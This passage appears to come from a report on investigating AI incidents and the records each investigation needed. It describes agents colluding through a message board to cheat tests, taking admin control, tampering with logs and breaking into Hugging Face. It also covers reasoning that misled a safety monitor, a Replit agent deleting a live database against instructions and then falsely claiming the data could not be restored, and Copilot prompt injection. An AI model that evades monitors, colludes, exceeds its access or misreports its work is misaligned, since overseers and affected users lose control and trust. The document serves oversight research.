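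A model's written reasoning can mislead a reviewer, but leaving it out can hide an incident. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. In the case of the unreleased research model, however, the monitor caught the incident because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. It would be sensible to review important transcripts both with and without the reasoning.

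Anthropic also looked for causes in its training records. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises designed to teach the model appropriate limits and one without them. Employees found the version without them more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. An outsider could not have discovered this choice from the incident's transcripts, even with all of them.

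METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, and the two can extend this period. METR may examine transcripts from outside the incident dates, and employees may share confidential information with it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers had received the same level of access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff.

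The day after publishing its assessment, Anthropic corrected two details, including the number of systems the research model had entered. The staged reports that Sidhu and colleagues propose would suit corrections like these.

### Earlier signs of the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI incident began in similar tests of hacking skill, but it involved many agents working together. OpenAI published a technical report with this sequence of events:

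| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. | Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
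| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the server unavailable. | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and preserved its storage. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. | OpenAI had put new restrictions on the server. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI had not yet detected the break-in. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents. |
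| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident. | Staff had linked the activity to the intrusion on 20 July. |

The server outage shows how an agent's records can add to those of an ordinary software failure. Responders could identify an unauthorised user and changed settings from the server, but many agents shared one account, so its name could not identify which agent had acted. The later investigation traced the problem to test runs that began on 26 June. It also reconstructed what some agents had been trying to do.

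Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of its existence or importance in early July. A shortage of logs therefore doesn't explain the delay in recognising the danger. The agents' transcripts can't show why the information failed to reach those leaders. To find out, an investigator would need the responders' messages and notes, and interviews with the people involved. OpenAI is reviewing its response process separately.

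Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion and disclosed it three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. An organisation that an agent affects can be an important source for investigators, particularly when the agent's operator is not looking for signs of an incident. OpenAI's records were still needed to connect the intrusion with its tests.

### What outside reviewers could examine

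*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the first outside review of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. They state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

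In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the tests. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of the cheating. A reader of one agent's transcript could have learned what that agent did but not how far the cooperation had spread. The messages between agents made it possible to learn this, which supports Pustozerova and colleagues' case for keeping such messages.

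The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is another reason to keep a second record that they cannot change.

Greenblatt says the review covered 7–13 July, the dates OpenAI defined as the incident. A version of the report on Redwood's website gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the agents first exchanged messages.

OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the attack during the months when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. The model may have learned in training that these methods helped it complete tasks. Transcripts from July could fit that explanation, but to test it properly the reviewers would need training records from May and June, and ideally a chance to train a similar model without those episodes.

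According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR accepts that narrower reviews are useful because they can establish basic facts sooner.

Choosing the dates is a practical version of the problem that Sidhu and colleagues leave open. One week of transcripts covers most of the incident if it began with the attack on Hugging Face, but only the end if it began when agents first started to cooperate. A company under investigation has an interest in the narrower definition, so outside reviewers should be able to extend the dates if they find evidence of an earlier start.

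### Deloitte's invented references

The records behind a consultant's report are usually much thinner. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report on the system that penalises jobseekers, which Deloitte Australia had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book that its supposed author had never written. The report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

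Deloitte corrected the report in October and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge needed only the published report and his knowledge of the field to show that the references were false. Finding out where they came from is harder. In the corrected version, Deloitte said it had used tools based on GPT-4o, running in the department's own cloud account, to help check whether the system's computer code matched its requirements. That task does not obviously involve writing legal references, so the disclosure does not establish whether the same tools produced them.

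Rudge pointed out that, between the two versions, Deloitte had replaced some of the invented references with several real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. That is plausible, but an author might also add extra references after a public embarrassment to be safe.

The prompts and early drafts could show whether a model supplied the claims, the references or both. A record of approvals could show who checked the references, if anyone did. The tools ran in the department's account, so the client may hold some of the logs. Organisations that commission reports could avoid this uncertainty by stating in the contract who keeps such records and for how long.

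### A deleted database

In a software failure, the user's chat with the agent can provide much more detail. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes.

Lemkin's public account of the failure relied on screenshots of the session, which showed his instruction and the agent's admission that it had acted without permission. They also showed less reliable claims by the agent. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then did so with Replit's rollback feature. It also wrote that it had "panicked", an explanation he could not test.

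The chat could not show why an agent working on an unfinished application was able to change live data, because that depended on how Replit had set up its service. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a post-mortem and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. In the framework by Ezell and colleagues, ignoring the instruction was a cognitive error and the agent's unnecessary access was a contextual factor. Separating the databases limits the damage if an agent ignores an instruction again.

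Screenshots are also selective. An outsider would need the complete session log to see whether an earlier exchange had confused the agent about the ban on changes, and what it wrote immediately before the deletion. Tracing the fault through commits, as investigators do for security flaws, would not have helped much because the agent had damaged data rather than code.

### Which records answered which questions

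| Question | Case | Record that helped to answer it | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Anthropic | Full transcripts | Little about the main events, though Anthropic later corrected two details |
| Had similar incidents happened before? | Anthropic | Stored transcripts from other tests and from training | Whether the search could recognise a different kind of incident |
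| Did the model act because it misread the situation? | Anthropic | Transcripts, with reruns of the same models on edited evidence | How closely the reruns matched the original conditions |
| Did training contribute? | Anthropic | Training records and comparisons between versions | The root cause |
| Did training contribute? | OpenAI | None within the dates of the outside review | Whether the model learned the behaviour in May and June |
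| Did the agents cooperate? | OpenAI | Messages between agents | How the cooperation developed before the review period |
| Why did staff not stop the agents sooner? | OpenAI | Alerts and the responders' findings | Why leaders did not learn about the message board |
| What led Copilot to reveal private data? | EchoLeak | Public notices about the flaw | Whether Copilot recognised the instructions as malicious |
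| Were the references real? | Deloitte | The published report and a search for the sources | Nothing important for the references Rudge checked |
| Where did the false references come from? | Deloitte | The later disclosure and a comparison of versions, in part | Which tool or person produced them, and who checked them |
| Did the agent disobey an instruction? | Replit | Screenshots of the session | What the rest of the session contained |
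| Why could the agent change live data? | Replit | The company's statement about its databases | Why Replit had not separated them earlier |
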